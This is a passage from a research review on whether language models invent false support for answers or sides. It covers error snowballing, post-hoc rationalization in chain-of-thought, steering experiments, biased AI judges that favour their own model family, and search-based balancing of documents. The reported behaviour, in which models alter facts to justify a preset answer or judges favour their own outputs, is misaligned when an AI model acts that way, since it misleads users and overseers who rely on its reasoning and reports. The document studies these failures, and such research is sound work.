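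The ratio rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster. But the ratio rises partly because bigger models make fewer errors to begin with. For the smallest model, 74% of claims were unsupported even after a supported one, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The difference in mixed answers was 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for each of the other three.

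Chakrabarti also tried to interrupt the process by having a larger model rate the same possible next tokens as the model writing the answer. Where the two models' ratings differed strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to avoid the tokens with the most unusual differences, while keeping the average difference the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families, so a first false claim doesn't make later ones inevitable. But some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, since the adjustment relied on its ratings.

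Planting errors is a more direct way to test whether they cause others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports such an experiment on tasks with many steps. The more errors the researchers put into the record of a model's earlier steps, the less accurate the model was at step 100, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports similar effects on multiple-choice questions. With earlier mistakes in the conversation, models' performance fell by 10% to 62%, and their wrong answers often repeated those mistakes. They also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one. The researchers picked the planted mistakes at random from the available options, so the mistakes didn't depend on what the model would have favored.

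Recognizing an error doesn't always undo its effect. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft.

However, a series of false claims doesn't necessarily support a conclusion, as when a biography gives the wrong birthplace and then the wrong university. Chakrabarti's results suggest that an op-ed with one fake survey is more likely to contain another, but they don't show that both surveys would support the same side.

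### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change the facts they state to fit an answer. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?", where the correct answer to exactly one is "yes". The topics included the lengths of books and films, dates of death and the locations of towns. They left out famous examples and filtered out ambiguous questions. Sixteen models, one of them a base model, answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before giving a yes or no.

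The researchers flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions.
- The model's answers to that type of question leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The version it did worse on was the one where that lean led to the wrong answer.

They call this pattern "implicit post-hoc rationalization", meaning the model seems to choose an answer first and then write reasons for it. A second model checked the flagged pairs for facts that changed between the two versions.

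| Model | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs with altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with brief extended thinking | 0.04% | 100% |

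The percentages in the bottom rows are based on very few cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only seven flagged pairs, and Claude with brief extended thinking had two. All of these models have successors, and the low rates for the reasoning models suggest that the problem may now be rare on questions like these.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. It consistently gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it gave that book more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages in all ten, so both page counts for *The Great Hunt* supported a "yes" to the question asked.

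When asked whether one novel was longer than the other, Gemini answered "yes" whichever title came first, so it had no leaning about which was longer. This is good evidence that a model can produce false support without consistently favoring one side.

Letting the models answer "N/A" reduced the share of flagged pairs for only some of them. The share fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning didn't always help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% with a much larger thinking budget. On some questions, it responded that it lacked the information when given the small budget but made up reasons for an answer when given the large one.

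### Rationalization or faulty recall

Another possible explanation, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer. In that case the model isn't justifying an answer it has already reached.

One of their examples fits this explanation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking almost always said that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and also that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but put *Puratchikkaaran* before that year to support the first claim and after it to support the second. When the researchers asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude without extended thinking said it didn't know, and with extended thinking it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. Asking whether a film came out "later" may make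 late dates more likely, which would be enough to produce a "yes" both times.

In another example, GPT-4o had to say whether Zhao E or Bernard degli Uberti died earlier. When Zhao E's name came first, it always described her as a figure from China's Han dynasty. When the names were reversed, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six of ten answers and as an empress in one. But only three of those ten answers were wrong. In some of the others, the new biography supported the correct answer as well as the old one had, so the model must sometimes change the facts for reasons other than defending a wrong answer.

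The researchers still think rationalization is more likely. They argue that models often give the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the other, which suggests that the models select facts to suit the answer. This argument is weak because the researchers flagged only pairs in which the model did much better on one version. Such pairs would tend to have correct facts in one version and wrong facts in the other, whatever the cause.

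The paper's better evidence comes from pairs in which the model kept the facts the same but changed its argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, correctly comparing their latitudes. It usually also denied that the salt flat was south of the river, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Faulty recall can't explain this. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median share of pairs in which the model changed its argument but not the facts was 18%.

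The researchers also found signs of the bias in the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. A simple statistical model could use that state to predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often Llama answered "yes" to different types of question. But this was the best result from many combinations of layer and position, and the statistical model predicts an average tendency, not the answer to a particular question.

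Rationalization therefore seems to occur in the pairs where the argument changed. In the more common case, where only the facts changed, the evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If models rationalize, they should reason differently when they already strongly favor an answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability a model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question without reasoning, then had it reason step by step.

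Wan and colleagues mainly analyzed Mistral 7B on commonsense questions. When the model was more confident at the start, it reasoned more briefly, used more words to explain the chosen option and fewer to rule out the others, and was more likely to keep its initial answer. When it was confidently wrong, reasoning rarely corrected it. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people, but their evidence is mostly correlational, and easy questions could also produce short, one-sided explanations. They also didn't measure whether the explanations contained false facts.

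Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further by altering models' internal states to change their answers. They used five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each model and task, they recorded the internal state just before the reasoning began and calculated how the average state differed between runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no".

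This difference predicted the answers to new questions well. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. It predicted answers to logic puzzles less accurately. The researchers say this is because models often work out the answers to such puzzles while reasoning rather than beforehand. But on average, reasoning improved the models' accuracy almost as much on the sports questions, where the prediction worked much better.

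The researchers then added the difference to the model's internal state as it wrote, a technique called steering. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi "is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. Steering by the same amount in random directions changed fewer answers.

How often did the models invent support in this way? Cox and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. To check its consistency, they drew a random sample of 200 cases:

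| Reasoning after steering | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| False premises that supported the wrong answer | 47 |
| True premises that didn't support it | 40 |
| False premises that didn't support it | 108 |
| Rated as sound, apparently by mistake | 5 |

More than three-quarters of the cases contained something false, but the false statements supported the answer in only about a quarter. When GPT-5 mini classified the sample again, 82% of the labels stayed the same.

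The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly. That direct effect doesn't explain why the model called Messi a basketball player earlier in the text. The commitment was also fairly weak in some tasks. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a version that supported the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed.

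Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, may commit less. Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the same study. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two small reasoning models on a different kind of decision, whether to use a software tool. Steering changed up to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user wanted to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

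Researchers can also easily mistake other signals for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a model's internal state just before the model mentioned an option it would later reject. The state predicted the option about to be mentioned 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In a second setting, with a different model and task, the final answer was easier to read from the internal state than the next option mentioned. Being able to read an answer from a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model has committed to that answer, though this doesn't undermine the steering results.

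### Whether this extends to disputed questions

These experiments show that models sometimes give false support for an answer they have already settled on, but nearly all the experiments used arithmetic, facts, puzzles or multiple-choice questions. The number 9,677 is prime, so a model that has called it composite can only defend that answer with a falsehood or a bad argument. By contrast, a model can use real studies to defend either a "yes" or a "no" to a minimum-wage increase. On disputed questions, committing to an answer might therefore lead a model mainly to select true evidence for its side, and to invent evidence only when it can't recall enough true evidence.

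Loosely defined questions may make it easier for a model to adopt an answer it didn't reach itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with hints toward one option. The most effective hint was a fake earlier reply in which the model had given that option as its answer, followed by a request to explain the reasoning. Hints changed answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems. A request for an op-ed also supplies the conclusion and leaves the model to justify it. But Mirtaheri and Belkin measured changes in the answers, not false claims in the explanations.

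A direct test would use disputed questions on which a model's answers are about evenly split. Half of the prompts would ask for the verdict first, and half for the evidence first. If committing to an answer leads the model to invent evidence, the answers that start with a verdict should contain more false support for it, whether the verdict is "yes" or "no".

Commitment would affect the two kinds of task differently. In an advocacy task, the prompt commits the model to the assigned side, so commitment alone should add errors equally to both sides, which fits the demand view. In a neutral task that invites a verdict, the model picks the side itself. If it says "yes" to the minimum-wage increase in 95% of runs, nearly all of the false support will favor the increase, even if the model produces just as much false support per run when it says "no". The errors would then seem to result from the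 model favoring one side's evidence, although its leaning only determined which answer it gave first.

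## Separating preference from the strength of each side's case

An advocacy task assigns the model a side to argue, but one side may be easier to argue than the other. If fewer true facts support one side, even a model with no preference will make more false claims for it.

Questions with a right answer show how large this effect can be. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argue for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and told them they could use false information. The models made false statements in 94% of conversations when the assigned answer was wrong, but in only 7% when it was right. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, so a model told to argue for day 5 has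 almost nothing true to say. The model conceded in 54% of those conversations.

This doesn't show whether the models' preferences matter, because the researchers didn't record which answers the models would have chosen. They note that the models could answer correctly when asked, so the side the models favored was probably also the true one.

The last experiment did record persuaders' own answers when the persuaders were people. These participants answered all the questions first and then argued for randomly assigned answers, which contradicted their own 48% of the time. When the assigned answer was right, they didn't need to say anything false, but they still did in 35% of conversations. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. In these conversations, whether persuaders had originally chosen the answer they were defending made no clear difference to whether they said something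 false (odds ratio 0.87, p = .547). The experiment only recorded whether a conversation contained a false statement, though, so it could have missed a difference in how many there were.

### A checker that is harsher on one side

Suppose 15% of the claims for each side are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims on both sides, but also wrongly flags 5% of the true claims for side A and 15% of those for side B. It will report error rates of about 18% for A and 26% for B, although the real rates are equal.

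*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out the general rule for companies that use AI judges to test product changes. A judge that is equally accurate on the old and new versions only shrinks the measured difference between them. If it correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, a real improvement of 2 points will look like 1.7. But if it correctly labels only 87% of good outputs from the new version, but still 90% from the old one, the same improvement will look like a loss of 0.25 points. Checking more outputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

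As with the news classifier in the drift experiment, researchers therefore need to know how accurate the checker is on each side, not just overall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives similar advice for comparing models, and warns that when two results are close, even a small leftover bias can reverse their order. The validation of the checker in the US election experiment didn't measure accuracy separately for pro-Harris and pro-Trump messages.

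*PoliticsBench* (2026) provides direct evidence that AI judges can be off-center. It used three judges from different parts of the political spectrum (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-leaning text an average of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and one written to be balanced 15.5. The last text may not have been perfectly balanced, but the judges' scores for it were close together, so a panel of judges can agree and still share a bias.

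Models also judge a statement differently depending on who they are told wrote it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions that differed only in the supposed author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the author was given as "a person from China", and the drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, its agreement was about 24 points lower than when no author was named.

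These ratings measured agreement, not accuracy, but a checker could make the same kind of mistake. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly reports that telling an LLM judge whether a text is its own or another model's can shift its verdict in either direction.

Researchers can reduce these risks by hiding the author and using more than one checker. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested how models treat countries in political conflicts, used Claude as its judge and tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never scored answers from its own model family. It had a second judge rescore everything and tried hiding the countries' names, and neither check changed the main conclusions.

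Human checkers aren't a perfect standard either. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes earlier research in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts. They agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. Another option is a politically balanced panel, which Mosleh, Yang and colleagues used in a 2024 *Nature* paper to study whether social media companies punished conservatives unfairly. According to Reason, 970 Republicans and Democrats rated the trustworthiness of news sites, and by those ratings right-leaning users still shared more low-quality news. An unequal result therefore doesn't prove that the checker is biased.

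### More claims, or more checkable ones

Suppose two op-eds each contain two invented statistics. One also has 18 real statistics, while the other has six and fills the rest with opinion. The invented share is 10% in the first and 25% in the second. Researchers should therefore report the number of false claims per op-ed as well as the percentage of claims that are false.

Longer responses also tend to contain a higher share of errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 5.5% of the facts in model-written biographies were wrong when the model had to write 100 words, and 9.5% when it wrote about 500. If a model writes more for one side, that alone could produce a gap of several percentage points between the two sides' error rates. Asking for the same length and the same number of checkable claims on both sides would remove most of this problem.

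A model may also refuse to argue for one side. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to write passages supporting potentially harmful claims, but readily wrote passages against them. If a model refuses the hardest assignments on one side only, that side's error rate will look lower than it should, so refusals and concessions need to be counted separately.

### Two models with opposite leanings

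Researchers can remove much of the confusion by comparing two models that favor opposite sides of the same question. Each model argues both sides. Call the models m1, which favors A, and m2, which favors B, and let *e* be the error rate. Then

preference effect = ½ {[*e*(m1, A) − *e*(m1, B)] − [*e*(m2, A) − *e*(m2, B)]}

A negative result means that models make fewer errors when they argue for the side they favor. Here is an example with invented rates:

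| Model | Arguing A | Arguing B | Gap, A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 (favors A) | 10% | 22% | −12 |
| m2 (favors B) | 16% | 20% | −4 |

The difference between the gaps is −8 points, so the preference effect is half that, −4. Both models make more errors when arguing B, but each makes fewer than the other when arguing the side it favors. m1's error rate is 6 points lower than m2's for A, and m2's is 2 points lower than m1's for B. These two differences average 4 points, which is the size of the preference effect.

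To see why the other influences cancel, suppose the rate starts at 14%. Arguing B adds 8 points for either model because B has the weaker case. m2's rate is 2 points higher on either side because it is a slightly worse model. Arguing the side a model favors subtracts 4 points. Together these give exactly the four rates in the table. The 8 points affect both models' gaps equally, so they disappear when we subtract one gap from the other. The 2 points raise both of m2's rates equally, so they don't affect its gap.

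Testing only one of the models would be misleading. With m1 alone, the 12-point gap would make the preference effect look three times its real size. With m2 alone, models would seem to make more errors for the side they favor, when they actually make fewer. A single model could also show no gap because its preference and the difference in difficulty between the sides offset each other, so the lack of a clear gap on the Massachusetts ballot question doesn't rule out a preference effect.

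The comparison also reduces the error from an unfair checker. The checker described earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of true claims for A and 15% for B, would report rates of 13.5% for A and 31.5% for B with m1, and 18.6% and 30% with m2. This widens m1's gap from 12 points to 18, but the preference effect only changes from −4 to −3.3, because most of the extra flagging for B affects both models equally.

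Research on AI judges shows how much difference such a design can make. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Judges from four families, including Qwen and Yi, compared answers from all four, making 9,312 judgments. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so when the researchers checked only whether judges supported their own family's answers more than other answers, Qwen judges looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi judges looked fair. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, by 7.6 points each. The other two families also favored their own answers, by 3.4 and 8.4 points.

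*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related correction. It compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. The correction is needed because some questions are hard to judge, and a judge may pick its own wrong answer for that reason rather than because the answer is its own.

### What the comparison does not remove

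The formula removes any difficulty that affects both models equally, but not differences in what each model has learned. If m1 favors A and has also learned more true evidence for it, the formula will count that extra evidence as part of the preference effect. A better pair would be two copies of the same base model, post-trained to favor opposite sides with as little new information as possible. Researchers could also use neutral prompts to have both models list the evidence for each side, and check whether they can recall similar amounts.

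General habits can look like preferences too. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and had another model judge whether the replies were accurate. These are the results for claims presented without citations:

| Model | Error rate on true claims | Error rate on false claims |
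|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 19% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 11% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 17% |

Which kind of claim is harder varies by model, possibly because some models tend to go along with what they read while others tend to doubt it. If we treated the true claims as side A and the false ones as side B, and compared Gemma 3 4B with Claude Haiku 4.5, the formula would give a "preference effect" of about −19 points, although neither side has any political content. The models were responding to claims, not arguing for them, but similar habits could affect op-eds if one side's usual talking points are less accurate. Using many questions would help, as long as m1's favored side has the stronger case on some and the weaker case on others.

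The formula also assumes that difficulty adds the same number of points to every model's error rate, but it might multiply the rate instead. Suppose arguing B doubles any model's errors, so that m1 goes from 5% to 10% and m2 from 10% to 20%. Neither model has a preference effect, but the formula gives +2.5 points. Choosing models with similar overall error rates or comparing ratios instead of point differences reduces this problem. In the main example, both comparisons lead to the same conclusion, and the ratios show about 25% fewer errors on the favored side.

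Finally, a checker may judge a claim by whether it suits its author. In an example from Germani and Spitale, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. A checker that knows which model wrote an op-ed could similarly penalize m1 for arguing B. This penalty would not cancel out, because it depends on the combination of model and side, just as a real preference effect does, so it is essential to hide the author from the checker.

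### How many claims it takes

A study needs about 690 independent claims in each of the table's four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect at the 5% significance level. The average error rate in the example is 17%, so with *n* claims per cell, the standard error of the preference effect is about √(0.17 × 0.83 / *n*). For that chance of detection, the standard error must be at most 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4 percentage points.

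But claims in the same essay aren't independent, since an essay with one false claim is more likely to contain another. With ten claims per essay and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,300 claims per cell. That is roughly 130 essays per cell, or more than 500 in total. Detecting a 2-point effect would take four times as many essays.

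An imperfect checker further increases the number of claims needed. With the unfair checker from the example, the effect shrinks to 3.3 points and the measured error rates rise, so each cell would need about 1,250 claims even if the claims were independent.

Errors can also cluster by topic. When GPT-5 argued for right answers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, it made false statements in 23 conversations, and 11 of those were about a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The model repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong. Researchers who used only a few topics could easily mistake one such error for a preference, however many essays they collected.

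### Whether anyone has done this

No published study seems to have used this design to measure false claims. In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues had twelve additional models write for both Trump and Harris, which is most of what the design requires. But they didn't measure the models' leanings, and if all twelve favored Harris, comparing them can't separate the effect of preference from the difficulty of arguing each side.

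In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) came close to separating preference from the strength of each side's case, using a different task. They set up a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of GPT 5.1 and had people use them to check political headlines. The headlines were evenly divided between true and false, and between those that would help Democrats and those that would help Republicans. The left-leaning version correctly labeled 88% to 91% of the true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. The article doesn't break accuracy down by which party a headline helped, so it doesn't show whether each version made fewer mistakes about headlines that suited it. Each version could search only news outlets on its own side, so any difference might have come from the sources.

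Two debate experiments had other parts of this design. Carro and colleagues measured each model's leaning before the debates. But when two models chose opposite sides, the researchers ran the debate twice without having the models swap sides, and they didn't check the facts. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) crossed two models with assigned positions and opposite wordings of the same issue in 480 debates, but it studied how opinions shift during a debate, not whether the arguments were accurate.

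The large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues may already contain much of the necessary data, but it lacks each model's own answer to the same questions. Researchers could still collect those answers from the study's openly available models, but not from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

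## Whether retrieval removes the asymmetry

If models make more errors for one side because they can recall less real evidence for it, retrieval should help, because it finds documents and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. In the minimum-wage example, a model that can recall only eight findings against an increase invents two more when someone asks for ten. If it searched the web and found two more real ones, it would not need to invent any.

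Retrieval could make a model more accurate without making it equally accurate for both sides. Suppose that, without search, 10% of a model's claims for the increase and 20% of its claims against it are false, and that search halves both rates, to 5% and 10%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but claims against the increase are still false twice as often as claims for it.

A model can also favor one side without making any errors. A summary with nine true findings for the increase and one against it would pass a fact-check, but it would mislead readers if the research were evenly divided. So we need to ask separately whether retrieval reduces false claims, whether it makes error rates more equal between the two sides, and whether it produces a balanced selection of true claims.

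A test of four chatbots by Forum AI, which evaluates how AI systems handle news, shows that answers can be accurate without being balanced. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. More than half of the answers therefore failed without containing a factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the flaws, so the 90% depends partly on what the judges considered a clear lean.

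### Where a side can enter

Suppose the columnist sends the same request to a chatbot that can search the web. The chatbot first has to write a query. It might turn a request for an op-ed in favor of the increase into "benefits of raising the minimum wage", which will mostly find pages that support the increase. Even a neutral question can lead to a slanted query if the chatbot uses one side's wording.

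A search engine then ranks the pages, largely by relevance, and the system keeps a few of them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that every page can be highly relevant while all of them take the same side.

When the model reads the pages, it may skip or change a finding that conflicts with what it learned in training. When it writes, it may add details that appear in none of the pages, especially if the search found too little evidence for the op-ed.

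Some systems also decide whether to search. A model that is confident about a false claim may not look it up, so the errors that search could fix most easily may go unchecked.

### With and without search in the US election experiment

The US election experiment, in which chatbots argued for Harris or Trump, provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The system that talked to voters combined GPT-4o with Perplexity. One AI agent decided whether to search, a second ran the search, and a third wrote the message. If the first agent decided against a search, the third wrote from the prompt alone, so some messages may have involved no search.

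By contrast, Lin and colleagues describe no search step for the twelve other models that later wrote opening messages, including GPT-4o on its own.

With search available, the opening messages averaged 66 out of 100 for accuracy, versus 54 for GPT-4o alone. The gap between pro-Harris and pro-Trump messages was about 35 points, compared with an average of 48.7 across the twelve other models. This suggests that search narrows the gap but leaves much of it in place.

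The gap seems to have shrunk only about as much as overall inaccuracy. Based on the published scores, the twelve models averaged between 46 and 53, roughly 50 points short of a perfect score. The system with search fell 34 points short, about a third less, and its gap was a little over a quarter smaller. This resembles the hypothetical drop from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, where both sides improve but one remains much less accurate.

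Even the 35-point figure may be too low, because the fitted line it comes from overstates the average score of the opening messages by about five points. If the pro-Trump messages account for the whole discrepancy, the opening gap was about 44 points, not far below 48.7. That is an extreme case, but the pro-Trump messages improved the most after the opening, so they probably account for much of the discrepancy.

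The comparison has other problems. Nobody randomly assigned the search tool, and the system that had it also divided its work among several agents. The twelve other models wrote their messages after the election, when a checker that searches the web could find different pages. The checker was a Perplexity model, so it may have found some of the same pages as the system with search, which would make that system's claims easier to confirm. A cleaner experiment would switch search on and off at random for one model and have it argue for both candidates each time.

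### What the search brings back

Search can also introduce false claims, because a chatbot can repeat false stories it finds on the web, including ones published after its training ended. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories in the news. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. TIME notes that they gained web search during that year. Search may not have caused the rise, since the models also changed in other ways.

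These repeated falsehoods could be more common on one side even if the model favors neither. David Rand has suggested that the internet contains more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left. If so, a chatbot searching for support for a right-wing position would find more inaccurate claims than one searching for support for a left-wing position. It might invent fewer surveys but repeat more rumors, so its error rate for that side could stay high.

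Chatbots may still filter out falsehoods better than an ordinary search does. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines. A search engine counted as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. But the chatbots' answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results did.

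In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about midterm election candidates and issues that had appeared on 12 partisan American websites posing as local news outlets, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Two of the company's analysts described the audit in *Politico Magazine*, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

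| Answers that cited at least one of the sites | Share of 168 answers |
|---|---|
| Any of the 12 sites | 48.2% |
| A left-leaning site | 36.3% |
| A right-leaning site | 11.9% |

ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site was partisan.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts caution that this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. In that case, even a search tool with no political leaning would return more of their articles. The audit also counted citations rather than false claims, and a partisan article can be accurate.

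The 48.2% is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard based its questions on stories these sites had covered. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells labels that tell users whether a news source is reliable (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026).

A month later, Huo reported for NPR on another network of such sites in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). One test question was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan. It cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network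 in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

McCann's plan may well be real and detailed, but an opponent with an equally detailed plan and no such website could look less prepared, even if every sentence in the answer were true. The sites in NPR's test promoted Democrats, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT would treat a similar Republican network differently. Huo also found that Google's products did not promote the sites, so companies can reduce the problem when they design a search tool.

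### Balancing the documents

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a collection of documents is accurate but one-sided. They wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and gave a model access to about 52,000 documents. They then added 588 documents that argued for one side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of the added documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

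Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question in a few sentences, using only the documents the search supplied. Another model classified each answer as for, against or neutral. The score is the average over all questions, from −1 (all against) to +1 (all for). The answers shifted toward the side the added documents took, and shifted further as more were added.

To counter this, the researchers trained a small model to label the search results by side. The system then passed on two documents in favor, two against and one neutral, where it could find them, instead of the top five results. They also tried a prompt warning that the documents might be one-sided and asking the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. These are the scores with the most lopsided collections:

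| What Claude received | Added documents in favor | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five results and the warning | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced documents | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced documents and the warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Balancing the documents accounted for most of the reduction in the asymmetry. The warning had less effect on its own, probably because a prompt can't supply arguments that are missing from the documents.

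Choosing varied documents was not a reliable substitute for choosing balanced ones. The method tested was a standard one that avoids picking documents with similar content, but documents that make different arguments can still all take the same side. When the added documents argued against, the score was −0.15 with this method and +0.04 with balanced documents, even though this method selected slightly fewer of the added documents. When the added documents argued in favor, the two methods didn't clearly differ.

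Balancing and the warning together also brought all the average scores of four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, to within about 0.06 of zero. When the added documents argued in favor, three of the four kept a small but detectable tilt in that direction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' own tendencies, the judge or the style of the documents could explain this tilt. It might also be a general habit of agreeing, since the questions covered so many topics.

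An average near zero doesn't mean each answer was balanced, because strong answers for and against can cancel out. But a separate test, without the added documents, suggests individual answers improved. GPT-5.4 rated their coverage of the arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with balancing and the warning, up from 4.0 without them. Its accuracy ratings hardly changed (4.76 and 4.79), though they had little room to rise.

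A fixed quota can make one-sided evidence look evenly divided. If nine good studies support a claim and one poor study opposes it, the quota would still pass on equal numbers from each side. Equal numbers make sense for the questions the researchers chose, which have no widely accepted answer. The labels were also unreliable, since the model misjudged the side of at least one of the five documents in roughly a quarter of the cases.

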